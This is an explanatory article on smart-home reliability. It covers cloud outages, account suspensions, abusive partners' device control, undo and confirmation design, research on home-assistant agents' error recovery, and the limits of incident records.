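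The best protection for an empty house in winter is a separate mechanical thermostat set to a low temperature, such as 50°F (10°C). On a simple heating system, an installer can wire it so that either thermostat can start the furnace. The mechanical thermostat has no software or battery to fail, but it won't heat the house if the furnace breaks down or the power goes out. Many boilers have their own frost protection, but this may protect only the boiler, not a distant bathroom.

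Replaceable batteries also help. On the model that Google sells simply as the Nest Thermostat, a manual restart involves taking out two AAA batteries and putting them back. A resident who keeps a spare pair can replace flat batteries in a minute instead of charging the display for more than an hour.

None of these safeguards gives a customer control of the air conditioning during a utility's lock. Anyone who can't tolerate a hot house should check before joining whether the programme has emergency events that customers can't opt out of. One-Stop Efficiency Shop's *Common questions about ecobee3 lite smart thermostats* (2020) explains that Xcel's programme for businesses let customers cancel as many "voluntary events" as they needed, but reserved the right to remove those who did so often.

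### Early Nest models since October 2025

On 25 October 2025 Google ended support for the first two generations of the Nest Learning Thermostat, which date from 2011 and 2012, and for a European version from 2014. Owners can still change the temperature and edit schedules on the device, according to Google's announcement, and can also switch modes, according to Droid Life's *Google Sets End Date for Nest Thermostat 1st Gen and 2nd Gen*. Manual control therefore still works after the end of the online service, which is not true of every connected device.

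Google's *End of support for Nest Learning Thermostats (1st & 2nd gen)* lists what owners lost. They can no longer check or control the thermostat from a phone or receive its notifications, so the owner of a weekend home gets no warning if the heating fails. Home/Away Assist has also stopped, so it can no longer make mistakes when using phones to guess whether anyone is home. The thermostats no longer receive software or security updates, which prevents another bad update like the one in 2015 but also means that remaining faults will not be fixed.

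The old thermostats no longer shut off the heating in an emergency when signaled by Nest Protect, Google's smoke and carbon monoxide alarm. This may be the most serious loss, though residents never notice it in daily use, because a faulty furnace could be producing the carbon monoxide. The alarm should still sound, but somebody now has to turn off the furnace, and if the alarm is for carbon monoxide, people should leave the house first.

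## When the override depends on an online account

Google has ended the online service for the oldest Nest thermostats, but owners can still adjust them with the dial. Many newer devices have no dial or switch that controls all their functions, so residents depend on an app or a voice assistant. Both usually need the maker's servers and an account with the company. Residents can therefore lose control of a working device if a data centre fails, the company suspends the account, or the account belongs to somebody else.

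### Two controls that share a server

Suppose that an app and a voice assistant each fail 1% of the time, independently of one another. (All the figures in this example are invented.) A resident would have neither only 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. Now suppose that both also need the same server, which is down 0.5% of the time. If $p$ is the failure rate of each control and $q$ that of the server, then

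$$P(\text{neither works}) = q + (1-q)\,p^2 = 0.005 + 0.995 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.51\%$$

That is about 45 hours a year, roughly 50 times as long as before, and the server accounts for 98% of it. As with the keyless lock whose electronic controls shared a motor, only a backup that doesn't rely on the shared part helps much. A wall switch that independently failed 1% of the time would cut the total to about 27 minutes a year.

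IsDown's *Outage in Ring* (2023), a copy of the status notice from Amazon's Ring, records that on 26 May 2023 Ring Alarm systems could not change status through the Ring app or Alexa for about 47 minutes. Asking Alexa after the app failed would not have helped, because both relied on the same broken service. The notice does not mention the alarm's keypad, which may have kept working.

The 0.5% invented for the example is somewhat high for Ring. Pingoru's *Ring Outage History* (2026), a log taken from Ring's status page, lists four incidents in the year to 12 November 2025 that affected logins, the alarm's modes or most of the system. They lasted about 14 hours in total, or 0.16% of the year. At that rate, both controls in the example would fail about 0.17% of the time, which is still 17 times the rate for independent controls.

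Nearly 90% of those 14 hours fell on a single day, which an annual average doesn't show. This matters to residents because an app glitch may pass if they try again a minute later, while a long server outage leaves them without the control for a whole night or working day.

### Yale's app in October 2018

Double Glazing Blogger (2018), who writes about the British window and door trade, described an early outage using the lock maker Yale's public messages. On 10 October, Yale's British branch announced "unplanned network maintenance" that might take up to 24 hours. The next day it reported that an unforeseen problem during the repair had made the app completely unavailable. Service seems to have returned for most customers within days.

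Some customers wrote on Twitter that they were locked in. Yale replied that this could not happen because its locks always had a mechanical override. That was apparently true indoors, where the Conexis L1, one of the affected products, has a thumbturn. But the L1 has no keyhole outdoors, so Yale's answer did not help customers who were outside and usually used the app to get in. The previous model did have an outdoor keyhole, hidden under a sliding part of the handle.

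### How one fault in Virginia reached doorbells and beds

The long disruption in Ring's record was on 20 October 2025, when a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, disrupted many online services. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains the cause. DynamoDB is a database that many other services use, and they find it through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. AWS software updates the directory entries by applying a series of plans, each listing the available machines.

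AWS ran three independent copies of the program that applies these plans, so that the failure of one would not matter. On the night of 19 October, one copy was unusually slow. While it was still working through an old plan, a second copy finished applying a newer one and started deleting outdated plans. At that moment the slow copy overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had checked only at the start that its plan was the newer one, and this was no longer true. The second copy then deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and this left the database's entry in the directory empty.

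The automation could not repair an empty entry, so engineers had to do it by hand. They had found the problem by 12:38 am Pacific time, 50 minutes after it began, and restored the directory by 2:25 am. But other systems had such large backlogs of work that the disruption lasted until 2:20 pm. One of them failed under the load, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering it.

Two of the extra copies meant to prevent an outage caused this one by interfering with each other. A backup for AWS's support centre failed for a related reason. The centre switched to another region as designed, and AWS had built it to bypass the system that holds account details if that system did not respond. But the system responded with invalid data, so the bypass did not take effect and the centre blocked legitimate customers for almost three hours.

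OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025) reports that users of Ring doorbells and Alexa speakers were among those who complained that day. Other homes lost much less. Two Pingoru status notices, *Ring incident* (2025) and *Resideo incident* (2025), and the forum thread *Is SmartThings having issues?* (2025) allow a comparison.

| System | What stopped or slowed down | What still worked |
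|---|---|---|
| Ring | Doorbells, cameras, apps, stored recordings, the link with Alexa | Not stated |
| First Alert by Resideo (alarms and thermostats) | Logins to the app, which could take 90 seconds or longer | Manual control of devices, delivery of alarms |
| Samsung SmartThings, according to users | Control through the app, linked online services | Some routines that ran on the hub in the home |

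Resideo's notice is the most reassuring of the three, because alarms did not depend on the part of the system that had slowed down. Anyone who could not log in could still walk over to the device and use it. The SmartThings reports are less consistent. One user's local routines kept running, but the app could not control the same devices. Another user restarted the hub, and it connected to the home internet, but trying to run a routine still gave an unexplained error.

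Ring's customers also lost part of their escalation path. At 7:23 am Pacific time, the company warned that calls to its support line might not get through. AWS says a second round of problems with Amazon Connect, its call-centre service, began at 7:04 am, when callers started to hear busy tones or silence. Ring did not say in its notice which system its phone line used, but the timing suggests that the doorbells and the support line both depended on AWS.

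Some functions may not return when an outage ends. On 14 November, 25 days after the outage, Sonos told owners in *Alexa AWS October 20 Outage* (2025) that their speakers might still be disconnected from Alexa and that they would have to reconnect them by hand. Sonos closed the incident on 5 December. One SmartThings user found that some simulated switches did not work until a routine activated them again. These problems are easy to mistake for a new fault because by then every status page shows normal service.

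### Two outages in the summer of 2026

On 23 July 2026, Alexa stopped connecting with Ring devices. *Amazon Alexa was down* (Younker, 2026) says the problem began at about 11:30 am Pacific time and mentions delayed doorbell announcements and more than 2,000 reports on Downdetector, a site where people report outages. Many more homes may have had the problem without reporting it.

Ring's status log lists no incident for July. Perhaps the fault lay with Alexa, and Ring's doorbells kept sending alerts to phones. But anyone who relied on a kitchen speaker to announce visitors would have missed them. A resident who links two services has to check the status of both, and possibly neither company will treat a failure of the link between them as its own.

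In August, a server problem at Petlibro, which makes automatic pet feeders, left some feeders offline. TechSpot's *Petlibro outage left some smart feeders offline and pets missing scheduled meals* (2026) describes the fault as a communication problem between the app, the devices and the servers. A feeder that stores its meal schedule, which needs very little memory, and keeps its own clock can continue serving food without a connection. Working offline matters more for a feeder than for a lamp, because people use feeders when nobody will be home to notice an empty bowl.

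### A bed that learned to work without the cloud

Eight Sleep sells the Pod, a mattress cover that heats and cools the bed, with an optional base that raises the head or feet. Customers had an uncomfortable night during the October 2025 outage, and the chief executive, Matteo Franceschetti, apologised the same day and promised to make the product "outage-proof". According to BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025), the company began releasing an outage mode the day after the failure. This mode let the app connect directly to the bed over Bluetooth.

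According to Eight Sleep's *Making the Pod outage-proof*, this backup lets users turn the Pod on or off, change the temperature, silence an alarm that is sounding and lower the base to flat. The bed stores its measurements and uploads them later. It does not adjust the temperature by itself, because the software that recognises sleep stages runs on the servers. Users cannot set new alarms, and the bedtime schedule does not start, so they have to switch the bed on themselves.

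If the Pod loses its Wi-Fi connection, it activates the backup by itself after five minutes, but if Eight Sleep's servers fail, the company's incident team has to enable the backup for the affected beds. Someone at Eight Sleep must therefore notice the outage first, and the signal that enables the backup must reach the customer by a route that still works. Eight Sleep does not describe that route. The signal would be unnecessary if the bed offered Bluetooth control whenever the server did not respond to its requests.

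Even so, this is a good fix. It restores the functions people need at 3 am and leaves out the ones that can wait. The app also shows when it is in backup mode, so users know why some features are missing. The speed of the first release suggests that the Pod already had the hardware it needed. If so, the company could presumably have made the app work without the servers before October 2025, but it had not.

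### The suspension of Brandon Jackson's account

A household can also lose access to its account while the servers are working. In 2023 Amazon suspended the account of Brandon Jackson, an American homeowner, after a delivery driver complained about him. Nearly all the details come from Jackson himself, and several news sites repeated them.

The driver left a package when nobody was home, and Jackson's doorbell played an automated message, "Excuse me, can I help you?" The driver, who was walking away with headphones on, reported hearing a racist remark. By the next day, according to Bitdefender, Amazon had suspended Jackson's account. His Echo speakers were logged out, and he did not know why.

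Jackson found an email with a telephone number and called it, half suspecting a scam. Fox Business' *Amazon customer claims company locked him out of smart home devices* reports that he reached an executive, who asked whether he knew why he had lost access. When Jackson said he was not sure, the executive's tone became somewhat accusatory, and he was told that the remarks had come from his "Ring doorbell", although the doorbell was a Eufy, made by a different company.

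Jackson checked his recordings and sent Amazon the video. Amazon took several days to review it, and he regained access six days after the lockout, according to The Blaze's *Amazon confirms it shut down man's smart home*. In The Western Journal's *Amazon Brazenly Locks Man Out of His Smart Home After False Allegation*, he complained that nobody phoned, apologised or emailed to tell him the account was open again.

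The driver made an understandable mistake, and Amazon had good reason to take a complaint of racist abuse seriously. But the company acted before asking Jackson about the complaint, and then judged his evidence itself. The reports mention no one outside Amazon he could have appealed to. The penalty also had little to do with the complaint, since logging out his speakers protected nobody. A company can protect its drivers from a customer by no longer delivering to the address.

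Jackson later explained that his smart home ran "mostly locally" and that Alexa was only one way of controlling it, so he had not really been in the dark for a week, despite what some headlines implied. His doorbell came from another company and still had the recording that cleared him. A household that had bought all its devices from Amazon and controlled them only through Alexa would have lost much more, and might have had to ask Amazon for the video.

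A single case does not show how often this happens, but the remedy does not depend on how common it is. Companies that sell both groceries and door locks could let a suspended customer keep control of devices already in the home, at least until someone has reviewed the complaint.

### When a partner holds the account

Most smart home systems give one person, usually whoever set them up, more control than other users. That person can add and remove users, change door codes and read the history, often from anywhere. In many families, managing the system is a chore that falls to whoever likes gadgets, but in an abusive relationship this access lets one partner watch and control the other.

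For *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed, Palmer and colleagues interviewed 39 survivors of abuse by a partner and 50 professionals who work with survivors. They found that abusers rarely needed technical skill. Many used the ordinary controls of a device or account they owned, paid for or had set up. Security features that keep strangers out don't stop these abusers, because they are authorised users with the right password.

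*Thermostats, Locks and Lights* (Bowles, 2018), a *New York Times* article based on more than 30 interviews with victims, lawyers, shelter workers and others, describes how victims can experience this at home. One woman's air conditioner switched itself off. The code for another's front door changed every day, and a third kept hearing the doorbell when nobody was there. Each of these could also be a misfire like those in earlier sections, and a victim who reports one may hear that the device is faulty or that she must have imagined it.

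A history that showed who gave each command would help distinguish a device fault from abuse, but the account holder often controls who can see it. An abuser can also use the same history to see when the front door opened and who came in.

Manual controls matter more in such a home, but someone using an app can override them. If a woman turns the thermostat up and her former partner turns it down again from his phone, the system normally follows the latest command. A designer could instead give changes made at the thermostat priority for some hours. That would also block legitimate uses, such as an owner remotely turning down the heating that a holiday guest has left on, so it would have to be a setting that residents can choose at the device itself.

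### Why removing an abuser can remove the victim too

Suppose a man set up the lock, cameras and thermostat in a house under his account and invited his wife as a member. He moves out, and she stays. Members usually can't remove the owner. If she asks the company to do it, the company gets a request from a secondary user to remove the paying customer, and it can't easily tell whether she is a victim or is trying to shut a victim out.

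If the company closes his account, her membership may disappear too, because it exists only as part of that account. She could also lose the door codes, schedules and recordings, some of which she may need in court. Jackson's suspension had a similar but smaller effect, disconnecting every speaker on his account at once.

She may not be able to take control by resetting each device to its factory settings and registering it under her own name, because many makers tie a device to the first account until its owner releases it. Makers do this to make stolen devices worthless, but it also locks out a wife whose husband owns the account. A reset also erases local settings and may alert the owner that the device has gone offline. People who support survivors often advise planning such changes in advance, since an abuser who suddenly loses control may become more dangerous.

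A better design would let the company split a household's account. The remaining resident would get a new account with the devices, codes and a copy of the recordings, and the former partner would lose access without affecting anyone else. American law already requires something similar for phones. Under the Safe Connections Act of 2022, a phone company must separate an abuse survivor's line from a shared contract within two business days of a valid request, which must include supporting documents. This requirement helps prevent false requests, but it also excludes people who have told no one about the abuse. Access to a lock is harder to divide than a phone contract, because two people may both have a right to enter the same house.

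### Strangers who take over cameras

Strangers have also gained control of home cameras through the owners' accounts. In a 2023 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that attackers had compromised the accounts of more than 55,000 American Ring customers between January 2019 and March 2020. Some used the cameras' speakers to threaten or insult the people inside, including children. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million to settle the case.

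Some intruders combined this with swatting, making a false emergency call to send armed police to someone's home. A federal indictment announced in Los Angeles in December 2022 accused two men of doing this in several states during one week in November 2020. Prosecutors said the men took over Ring cameras at the victims' homes, made hoax calls, streamed the police response online and taunted the officers through the devices.

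Such a call uses an escalation path to harm the household it should protect. The police have to treat it as real, and the residents do not know about it. An officer who hears a hostile voice from the doorbell may think it belongs to someone inside the house. The residents can unplug the camera, but only once they realise that somebody else is using it. In 2020 Ring made a second check at login compulsory, which helps to stop a stranger who has only the password but is less useful against a partner who can pick up the victim's phone.

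Owners can look for intruders in the list of devices that have logged in to their account, but the list can be wrong. In July 2025, a server update at Ring caused it to show incorrect login dates and device information for four and a half days, according to Pingoru. Ring saw no reason to believe that anyone had broken in. Someone afraid of a former partner could still have seen an unfamiliar entry and concluded that he was watching, with no way to check this from the list.

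### What the rules require

The European standard ETSI EN 303 645, which sets out basic security for consumer devices, recommends that devices keep operating and remain "locally functional" if they lose their network connection, and that they recover cleanly after a power cut. Makers should also build in resilience according to how important the device's function is, because an hour-long outage is a nuisance with a lamp but someone may need an alarm or a lock during that time.

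This standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and its outage provisions are recommendations. Britain made part of the standard compulsory in April 2024, but only the parts on passwords, reporting of security flaws and how long updates will last. A maker can therefore sell a device in Britain that does nothing without its server.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to protect the availability of a product's "essential and basic functions", even after an incident, where their risk assessment shows this to be relevant. It counts the maker's own cloud software as part of the product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions, so the requirement covers that software too. The Act classes smart locks, security cameras, alarms and home voice assistants as important products, which face stricter checks.

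| Date | What applies under the Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The act enters into force |
| 11 September 2026 | Makers must report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties, including the one on availability, apply to products newly placed on the market |

Makers must also normally provide security updates for at least five years. Products sold before December 2027 are exempt from most of the duties unless the maker changes them substantially, but the reporting duty still applies to them.

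How much this will help during an outage depends on what counts as an essential function. A maker could argue that a smart bulb's essential function is to give light, which it can still do from the wall switch, or that it is to respond to the app. The act does not require every device to work offline. Because its aim is security, it also does not cover a company's decision to suspend a customer's account, and it does not treat a partner who uses a valid login to turn off the heating as an attacker.

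### What local control solves

With local control, a command goes from a phone, switch or hub to the device over the home network, without passing through the maker's servers. The Matter standard works this way. When a resident adds a lamp, the controlling system and the lamp exchange digital credentials, and from then on the lamp accepts commands directly from that system. The system can still control the lamp when the internet is down or the lamp's maker has gone out of business.

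A smart home system can run routines locally without letting a person take control locally. The SmartThings user whose routines kept working in October 2025 could not operate those devices from the app. The lights would still have come on at dusk, but if a routine had done something unwanted, the user could not have stopped it in the usual way. A local system needs a local button, or an app that can connect to the hub without first logging in to a remote service.

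Local control also leaves several things dependent on the internet:

- Most voice assistants still send speech to a server, so a lamp that works locally may not respond to a spoken request.
- A resident who is away needs some online route into the home to see a camera or turn up the heating.
- Alerts to a phone outside the house and recordings stored online stop when the connection does.

If one hub controls every device in a home, a hub failure stops them all, just as a server failure would. But a hub failure affects only one household, which can restart or replace the hub without waiting for a company. An ordinary wall switch or metal key is still useful because it needs neither a hub nor a server.

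Matter lets a device belong to several systems at once, such as Apple's and Google's, each with its own credentials. If one company suspends a user's account, the user can still control the device through the other. But if a former partner added a smart lock to a second system, deleting him from the first leaves his access intact. The person who remains has to find and remove his system in the lock's list of connected systems, which not everyone knows exists, or reset the lock and set it up again.

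A household can check which devices depend on the internet by disconnecting the router from it for an evening, leaving the Wi-Fi on, and trying each device. This reveals a feeder that loses its timetable or a switch that only works through the cloud. The test may miss problems that occur when the maker's servers fail, though. An app may switch to a local connection immediately when the internet is cut off, but keep waiting for the server if the internet works and the server is down or returning errors.

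## Undoing a wrong action, and what incident records can show

A working control lets a resident stop a device's wrong action, but not always undo its effects. Switching off a lamp that came on by mistake fully reverses the error, but cancelling a false alarm after the police have arrived does not undo the callout. A device can therefore act more freely on uncertain information when a mistake would be easier to undo.

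### What an undo restores

| Wrong action | What the resident can restore | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A light comes on | The earlier setting, at once | Nothing, unless it woke somebody |
| The heating turns down | The setpoint at once, the warmth after a delay | Hours of cold, which can harm a frail person |
| A door unlocks | The locked state, in a second | Theft or worse, if somebody came in |
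| A speaker uploads a conversation | Nothing, though deletion limits later use | Any use already made of the recording |
| An alarm brings the police | Nothing once they have arrived | The lost police time, and perhaps a fee |

*Can You Undo It?* (2026), a paper on AI software that acts for its users, sorts actions into four classes: exact restoration, compensation, difficult recovery and irreversible effects. The lamp belongs in the first class. An unlocked door is harder to classify because relocking it may fully undo the mistake at first, but the effects can become irreversible while the household sleeps.

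The paper argues that an undo command does not by itself justify letting software act alone. The software must also have a record of the earlier state, permission to restore it and a tested recovery method. The undo must not destroy later work, and any promise to reverse an action must exclude outside effects that nobody can reverse. These conditions also apply in a home. If a system recorded only that a dimmed lamp was "on", its undo may bring the lamp back at full brightness. If somebody has turned up the heating since the mistake, an undo should leave that change alone.

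*Task-State Governance* (2026), which concerns software that operates apps, proposes that before the user confirms an undo, the screen should list the steps the software can reverse and mark those it can't. A home alarm could similarly show a message that cancelling will stop the siren but won't recall a video clip it has already sent.

### When to act, ask or only notify

Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, describe an approach by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, in which software compares the expected costs and benefits of acting on a guess with those of waiting for the user. A simple version for the home needs four quantities. Let $p$ be the probability that the resident wants the action and $W$ the cost of taking it when they don't, including the trouble of undoing it. Let $D$ be the cost of leaving a wanted action to the resident, and $q$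 the cost of asking, including the wait for an answer. If residents answer correctly and can ignore a notification at no cost, the expected costs are

$$\text{act: } (1-p)W \qquad \text{ask: } q \qquad \text{only notify: } pD$$

The device should choose the option with the smallest expected loss. Acting is better than asking when $p > 1 - q/W$, and asking is better than only notifying when $p > q/D$.

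Suppose a lock's app is 98% sure that the owner is at the door and wants to come in. All the figures in this example are invented. The owner takes 12 seconds to answer a question on the phone and 30 to get out a key. One wrong unlock in 600 lets in a thief, and the owner would give up 1,000 hours to avoid a burglary, so a wrong unlock is, on average, as bad for the owner as losing 6,000 seconds.

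| Choice | Expected cost for the door | Expected cost for a hall light |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 120 seconds | 0.12 seconds |
| Ask first | 12 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Only notify | 29 seconds | 12 seconds |

The lock should ask the user before unlocking. It should unlock without asking only when the probability that the user wants the door unlocked is above 99.8%, and below 40% it should stay locked without asking. For the light, the table assumes that an unwanted light wastes six seconds and that finding the switch in the dark takes 12. The light should therefore come on without asking, as it should whenever the probability that the user wants it is above one third. Asking would be worthwhile only if it took less than four seconds.

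A device can act alone at lower confidence when its mistakes are easier to undo. If automatic relocking cut the risk of a burglary after a wrong unlock by 90%, $W$ would fall to 600 seconds, and the lock could act alone at 98% confidence instead of 99.8%. Google's check is stricter for unlocking a door than for locking it, which follows the same logic.

In an emergency, asking the user first can be the most harmful choice because the wait does damage. If failing to announce a fire is 10,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, a smoke alarm should sound even when the chance of a fire is only about 1 in 10,000. Its alarms will often be false, so people need a quick way to silence it.

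The calculation depends on accurate inputs, so a device that is right 90% of the time when it reports 98% certainty will act too often. An automatic action may also benefit one person while a mistake harms another, as when an owner saves on heating and a guest gets cold. The device also needs a default for when nobody answers its question, and a front door should normally stay locked.

Unnecessary questions increase the burden of asking. *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House* (2026) studied a chat assistant for household reminders that often asked for information people had already given. The researchers then instructed it to ask only for the most important missing detail, restate the reminder for confirmation and finish. This reduces $q$ while keeping the confirmation step.

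### Designing for dismissal and correction

Amershi and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, wanted general rules for products that make uncertain guesses. They collected 168 recommendations from industry, the press and research, grouped them into 35 concepts and reduced these to 20 guidelines. Eleven team members tried the guidelines on 13 products, after which 18 remained. Three of them bear directly on a device that has made a mistake or may be about to:

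- Guideline 8 asks designers to make unwanted help easy to dismiss or ignore.
- Guideline 9 asks them to make it easy to edit, refine or recover when the system is wrong.
- Guideline 10 asks that a system unsure of the user's goal find out more or do less.

An autocomplete feature follows the last of these when it offers three or four words instead of inserting one. So would a lock that sends a question instead of opening.

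The researchers then asked 49 design practitioners to look for examples of each guideline in 20 popular products, including two voice assistants. After removing duplicates and misunderstandings, they had 785 responses. In 313 of these a product followed a guideline, in 277 it violated one, and the rest were neutral or judged a guideline irrelevant. One practitioner praised a voice assistant for showing a new reminder on the screen with the words "Tap to Edit". The guideline on explaining why a system did something was among the guidelines violated most often. An unexplained action is harder to correct. Owners of overheating Nest thermostats, for example, could not tell which service had changed the temperature.

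The study behind Microsoft's 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction shows that designers can recognise them in many products, but not that following them reduces harm. Its test of voice assistants covered only setting a reminder, which is far easier to undo than unlocking a door. An early draft also had separate guidelines on telling users when to take control and on handing over to a human where appropriate. The team found few examples of either and merged both into Guideline 10. That made sense for music recommendations and web search, but a resident with a jammed lock needs to be able to call a person. Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* warns against treating the guidelines as a simple checklist.

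### Rolling back a half-finished routine

A routine that fails halfway can be worse than one that never starts. If a cooling routine closes the window but fails to start the air conditioner, the room may end up hotter than before. *Home, SafeHome* (Ahsan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) presents a system that either finishes a routine or reverses the completed steps and informs the user. The system runs on a hub in the home, so it needs neither the internet nor new software in the devices.

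Users mark each command as "must" or "best-effort". In a routine for leaving the house, locking the door is a must and turning off the lights is best-effort, so a dead lamp doesn't stop the door from locking. But if a user marked both commands as musts and the lamp failed after the door had locked, a plain rollback would unlock the door of an empty house.

Some commands can't be fully undone. SafeHome can turn off a sprinkler that came on by mistake, but it can't recover the water. In such cases, it returns the device to its earlier state or follows an undo procedure that the user has written.

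Routines can also interfere with one another. Ahsan and colleagues ran one routine to turn on a set of real smart devices and another to turn them off. When the two started close together, some devices could end up on and others off. SafeHome's most flexible mode lets routines overlap but guarantees that the devices end up in a state that running the routines one after another could have produced.

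Tests of this mode ran in emulation, with scenarios based partly on records from three homes. One scenario was a morning in which four people started 29 routines on 31 devices within 25 minutes. Across the scenarios, routines took 0% to 23.1% longer than with today's uncoordinated method. In a separate test, a quarter of all devices failed at a random moment. The flexible mode abandoned more routines than the stricter modes but reversed the smallest share of the abandoned routines' commands, so residents would have seen fewer devices change back.

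SafeHome handles devices that stop responding, but not devices that report false information. If a lock reported "locked" while its bolt was two millimetres short, SafeHome would count the action as a success. Undoing an action can also be the wrong response. *RASC* (2026) gives the example of a robotic rubbish bin that gets stuck under a garage door. Shutting the door would restore its earlier state but might crush the bin, so the routine has a fallback that moves the bin back inside instead.

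When two residents want different things, software cannot determine the right state to restore. In a thesis that added user studies to this work, Yang (2022) concluded that designers must explicitly consider what residents need and want.

### Language-model agents that have to notice their own mistakes

An assistant built on a language model can create a routine on the spot, so nobody may have planned how to undo it. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 600 tasks in a simulated home. When a model controlled a device directly, invalid commands returned error messages, and more than 40% of the successful runs included a recovery from such an error.

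When a model scheduled an action, however, such as turning off the kitchen light when the dishwasher finished, the simulator confirmed only that it had stored the schedule. If the command later failed, the simulator sent no message. The researchers told the model to review its schedule before and after it ran, but it corrected at most 18.5% of its failures when one device had to wait for another, and none when two devices had to finish together. When the system immediately reported the failure, recovery rose to between 55% and 67%. Seo and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, since a real home can't always detect that an action has failed.

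Those follow-up tests centred on GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025, and newer models do better overall. In *SMH-Bench* (2026), which tested 13 models on 1,100 simulated tasks, the best model averaged 85.2%, but only 64.0% on scheduling. A control task counts as a success only if unrelated devices stay as they were, so an assistant that turns on the right lamp but also switches off the freezer fails.

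*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested how well six models handled recovery in 25 cases, such as power failures, cloud outages, conflicting sensors and updates that need reversing. It compared each model's commands with a list of correct ones, using a score that falls for both missing and unnecessary commands. Scores ranged from 33% to 49%, while the best result on ordinary commands for several devices was about 90%. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because a sensible recovery that differs from the listed one loses points.

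The researchers' figures hardly support their recommendation to handle failures with agents that act, observe the result and try again. Averaged over the six models, the two methods of this kind and the plain single attempt all scored between 42% and 44%, and with 25 cases, each score is uncertain by about five to ten points. Their live trial included a safeguard that is more useful to a resident: an authorised user could revoke the agent's access at any moment from the settings menu. This stops further mistakes but does not reverse earlier ones.

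*Trail* (2026), a home assistant that runs locally, treats "correcting the last action" as a separate type of request. If it switches on the wrong lamp, the resident can name the right one without repeating the whole command. To undo the mistake fully, such an assistant should also switch off the wrong lamp.

### Two manual controls that misfired

An override that relies on a touch panel or gesture sensor can itself produce false positives. The Nest Protect smoke alarm's Nest Wave feature let people silence some alerts by waving an arm near it. In April 2014, Nest warned that laboratory tests had shown that people could activate the feature unintentionally, according to ACHR News' *Nest Issues Consumer Safety Notice* (2014). Movement near the alarm during a fire could then delay the siren. People in a burning house tend to move about, and some wave their arms, so the feature was most likely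 to misfire during a fire, when a misfire could do the most harm.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission followed on 21 May with a recall notice, *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014). It covered about 440,000 alarms, all shipped with the gesture switched on. Nest removed the gesture through an automatic update, and owners could also get a refund. The update reached only alarms that were online and linked to an account, so other owners had to connect theirs first. Nest had received no reports of incidents or injuries.

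The second case involved the Google Home Mini, a small speaker that people could wake by pressing and holding its top. Artem Russakovskii, of the website Android Police, took one home from Google's launch event on 4 October 2017. According to his article, available through Zeus News, the touch panel registered touches that nobody had made, so the speaker woke thousands of times a day and sent recordings to Google. Even a knock on the wall could wake it. Russakovskii noticed only two days later, when he turned on a nearby television and the speaker kept responding to it.

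He wrote to Google that afternoon. An employee collected the speaker that evening, and the next day an update disabled the long press. Google also deleted the recordings that long presses had produced between 4 and 7 October. It told customers that the fault affected only speakers handed out at its events, not those ordered in advance, as Darrow (2017) also reports in *Eavesdropping Google Home Mini Units Are Igniting Privacy Concerns*.

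On 11 October Google went further and permanently removed every function of the top panel on all Home Minis. These included pausing music and stopping an alarm or timer with a tap (Android Police, 2017). The volume control on the side stayed. Google recommended voice commands instead, which work less well in a noisy room and not at all for someone who can't speak. Google later restored some of the touch control, according to Digital Trends' *Google Home Mini feature is (somewhat) restored following spying incident*.

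Both companies were right to act quickly, since neither a delayed fire alarm nor a private recording can be undone. But Google's permanent fix took a manual control away from every owner because of a fault in a small number of speakers. Turning the panel off by default and letting owners turn it back on would have protected privacy while keeping the control available to those who wanted it.

### What the records contain

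These two cases are well documented because one led to an official recall and the other happened to a technology journalist, but most misfires leave much less of a record.

| Record | What it offers | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI incidents monitor | Events from many countries, grouped from news articles | Faults that journalists did not cover |
| AI Incident Database | Reports that people submit and editors group by event | Faults that nobody submitted |
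| US product-safety reports | Consumers' accounts of injuries and hazards | Privacy breaches and everyday nuisances |
| Recalls | The fault, the remedy and the number of units | Faults that a maker fixes with an ordinary update |
| Lawsuits | Internal figures and evidence given under oath | Disputes that go to arbitration, and harm too small to sue over |
| Reviews | A known device in a known home | Rare faults and those that take months to appear |
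| Forum posts | Early reports from ordinary homes | Proof, and the owners who had no trouble |

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses AI to label the events in its monitor. Its entry *Amazon Faces Class Action Lawsuit Over Alexa's Deceptive Voice Recording Practices* groups six articles from July 2025. The software classed five as an "incident", in which harm has occurred, and one as a "hazard", in which harm might occur. Two articles that the same website published on the same day received different labels. The entry also treats the plaintiffs' allegations as direct harm, although the court has since dismissed the registered owners' claim.

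The same fault can appear in more than one official record, and copies of a record can differ from the original. Health Canada's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke + Carbon Monoxide Alarm* (2014) covers the same fault as the American notice, so a simple count of recalls would include it twice. A third-party copy of CPSC's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke + CO Alarms* (2014) lists one injury, but the official notice lists none.

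Forum posts record problems that never become news. TechSpot's *Smart home, dumb problems* quotes one Google Home user whose display was stuck on its starting screen for days and another who had to unplug everything every 48 hours. Such posts can alert a maker to a fault, but they don't show how many homes it affects.

### Why incident counts cannot rank products

The number of reports about a product in a year is roughly

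$$R = N\,m\,s$$

where $N$ is the number of devices in use, $m$ the number of mistakes each device makes in a year and $s$ the share of mistakes that reach the record. A buyer wants to know $m$, but most records contain only $R$.

In an invented example, a million homes own speaker A, which makes two mistakes a year in each home, and 50,000 homes own speaker B, which makes 20. If one mistake in 10,000 leads to a report, A gets 200 reports a year and B gets 100. Judged by the number of reports, A looks twice as bad, although B makes ten times as many mistakes per home.

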